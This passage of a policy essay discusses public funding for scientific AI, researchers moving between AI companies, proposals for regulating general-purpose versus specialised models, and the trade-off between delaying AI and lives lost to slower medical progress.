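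Genesis also doesn't draw a clear line between specialised and general AI. The RNA project would produce data for specialised models. Another, led by the University of California Irvine, will build a team of AI agents to manage underground geothermal reservoirs, and a third will develop a system that designs and runs particle accelerators autonomously. The Department of Energy describes the whole programme as "Super Intelligence for science". Some of this work may well advance general-purpose agents, which would increase *f* in the calculation above.

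Some of the money may also be taken from other research. Zhang writes that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. If the office did divert funds, the effect would depend on which projects lost money. Paying for AI by cutting the laboratories that make measurements would be particularly short-sighted, since future models will need their data.

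### Why markets underpay for forecasts

Private companies will usually spend too little on forecasts because most of the benefit goes to other people. Economists call something a *public good* if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. A weather forecast fully meets the first condition and largely meets the second, since a farmer who pays for one can tell the neighbours.

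Suppose a better monsoon forecast would be worth $2 a season to each of 10 million farmers and would cost $5 million to produce. The total benefit would be $20 million, so the forecast is worth producing. But if only one farmer in ten pays the full $2 and the rest hear about it for free, a company would take in $2 million and lose $3 million. Charging more would only encourage more farmers to ask a neighbour. A government could pay the $5 million out of taxes and give everyone the forecast, leaving farmers $15 million better off overall.

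The same reasoning applies to open databases of protein structures or genetic variants. A company that paid for one would also be helping its competitors. If it kept the data private instead, far fewer people would benefit.

Drugs are different, because a patent lets a company exclude competitors for a time. That helps explain why Isomorphic Labs could raise $5 billion from investors in November 2026, about as much as American agencies had committed to Genesis in July. Public money for scientific AI therefore achieves more in areas that investors neglect, such as forecasts for poor countries, shared measurements and diagnoses of very rare diseases.

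### Where the scientists are going

In June 2026, John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Both companies confirmed the move. On 5 August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to found Discovery Loop with three senior colleagues, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat. The group included both co-leads of Gemini (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind shakeup*).

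Discovery Loop wants to automate the whole cycle of research. 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026), a Chinese article about the founders, says the company's system is meant to propose a hypothesis, design an experiment, obtain the computing power, analyse the result and then repeat the process. The founders registered the company as a public-benefit company, an American legal form that lets directors pursue a social purpose as well as profit. Although the founders have left Google, 华尔街见闻's *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4* reports that its parent company, Alphabet, is investing in Discovery Loop and supplying it with cloud computing.

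Jumper, one of the people most responsible for AlphaFold, the best-known specialised model, has joined Anthropic, which makes general-purpose models, while leading builders of a general-purpose model have turned to science. Jumper may well continue to work on biology, since Anthropic has its own molecular biology laboratory. This is a very small sample, but the moves suggest that some of the best researchers now expect to advance science more through general-purpose agents than through another specialised model like AlphaFold.

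If so, talent moving into "AI for science" will not necessarily reduce the risk from general AI. Discovery Loop's plans include research on machine learning itself, so its success could speed up the development of general-purpose models.

Cao, who co-founded a start-up in this field, thinks that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all take science seriously but give higher priority to coding, sales and larger models. He sees this as an opening for smaller companies. Manyika (2026), a senior Google executive, describes in *Introductory Notes* a concern that academic and national laboratories are poorly suited to training large models and are losing researchers to companies, where most AI-enabled science now takes place. Graham (2026) reports in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that the Department of Energy has tried to keep some young scientists in public research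 with $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship.

### Data, computing power and prizes

Governments can increase support for scientific AI without restricting anybody. The most promising way is to pay for measurements and make researchers share them. Funders in other fields could require researchers to deposit their data in a public archive, as structural biologists already must. The rules should cover failed experiments too, because a model trained only on successes cannot learn what doesn't work.

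Public computing power would help universities more with some projects than with others. Many governments could easily provide enough to train another AlphaFold 2, but the agents that Genesis is funding may need much more.

Governments could also offer prizes where success is easy to measure. A government might offer $50 million for the first free model to predict heavy rain 20% more accurately than the best existing system over two full seasons. It would pay nothing if everyone failed, and it wouldn't have to guess which team or method was best. But prizes favour teams that can afford to wait for the money, and they work badly if nobody has collected the necessary data. The CASP contest could measure progress on protein structures because laboratories kept supplying new structures to test predictions against.

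### Limiting general models but not specialised ones

None of these measures would slow general-purpose AI. Limits on it would, but legislators would then have to decide which models to exempt.

The obvious method, regulating only models that cost a lot to train, may miss some of the models it is meant to catch. Buterin points out that SB 1047, a proposed California law, applied to models costing more than $100 million. AlphaFold 2, which cost at most about $1 million to train, would have been far below that limit, but so would DeepSeek-V3, a capable general-purpose model from China with a reported training cost of $6 million. A cost threshold would also exempt a cheap model that designs viruses.

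Aguirre's test works better because it is based on how autonomous, general and capable a system is. It would restrict a leading agent but not WeatherNext. It still needs a separate rule for biological models, which can be dangerous without being autonomous or general. Any exemption for "scientific" AI would encourage companies to describe their general-purpose models as scientific.

Buterin prefers to start with legal liability, which would let people sue for harm caused by an AI system. Weather models rarely cause damage that anyone could sue over, so liability would put little pressure on their developers, and legislators would not need to define specialised AI. He suggests holding users liable, as well as the companies that develop a model or offer it as a service. A less familiar proposal is to hold the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and causes a catastrophe, which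 would give the owners of an automated laboratory a strong reason to improve its security. But liability does little to restrain armed forces, and no company could pay the damages for a catastrophe that killed millions.

If something stronger were necessary, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. In one version, large-scale AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them each week. These bodies could only approve all the chips or none, so specialised models would get no exemption, and a hospital's chips would stop along with OpenAI's. Consumer computers would keep working, so the Indian monsoon forecasts could continue, because their AI models can run on a desktop. Training a large new genome model would probably have to wait.

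The pacing proposals of 2026 are narrower. In his November essay, Amodei calls for rules on the leading AI laboratories, including government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, concerns the automation of AI development. Neither proposal seems to affect a weather service or a university that trains a protein model. The proposals might come closer to covering a company like Discovery Loop, since they are partly meant to slow automated research on machine learning.

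### The cost of delaying cures

The main objection to slowing general-purpose AI is that people will die waiting for treatments it would have helped develop. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually enabled medicine to prevent 5% of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 3 million more deaths.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the delay reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today. The delay would break even if it reduced the chance by 3 million / 8 billion, or about 0.04 percentage points.

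| Length of delay | Share of deaths that AI would prevent | Lives lost to the delay | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 3 million | 0.04 points |
| 1 year | 50% | 30 million | 0.4 points |
| 10 years | 5% | 30 million | 0.4 points |
| 10 years | 50% | 300 million | 3.8 points |

These figures count only the lives of people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk. On the other hand, the figures leave out everything else that general-purpose AI might provide, such as higher incomes.

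A short delay therefore needs to reduce the risk only a little to be justified, while a delay of ten years, near the lower end of what Hassabis imagined, needs much stronger evidence. People disagree about whether delay would make AI safer at all. Aircraft and anaesthetics became safer partly because people used them, found faults and fixed them. A pause would interrupt that kind of learning, although people can learn this way only from failures they survive.

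Supporters of science-first policies reply that specialised models would continue to advance medicine during the delay. This is true, but these models would probably not make up the whole difference, because medical progress requires more than good predictions. MRI scanners, for instance, depended on an industry that could produce liquid helium in large quantities, which medical research alone would not have created. General-purpose agents might help with manufacturing, paperwork and logistics as well as the science, but this breadth also makes them harder to control.

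A better reply is that a lack of general-purpose AI may not be what is holding medicine back. If laboratories already have more hypotheses than they can test, and hospitals can run only a limited number of clinical trials, another year's worth of ideas may not bring many cures sooner. The harm from delay would then be smaller than in the table until somebody expanded the capacity to test treatments. It would be greater if AI could pick out the few ideas most likely to work.

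The replacement calculation applies to the harm from delay as well as the benefit. If one company stops for a year and rivals replace 90% of its work, the loss to medicine and the gain in safety are each about a tenth of what they would otherwise be. Large losses come mainly from a limit that nearly every developer obeys, which is also the kind most likely to reduce risk substantially. Paying for rain gauges and RNA structures would delay neither cures nor the race to build general-purpose AI.
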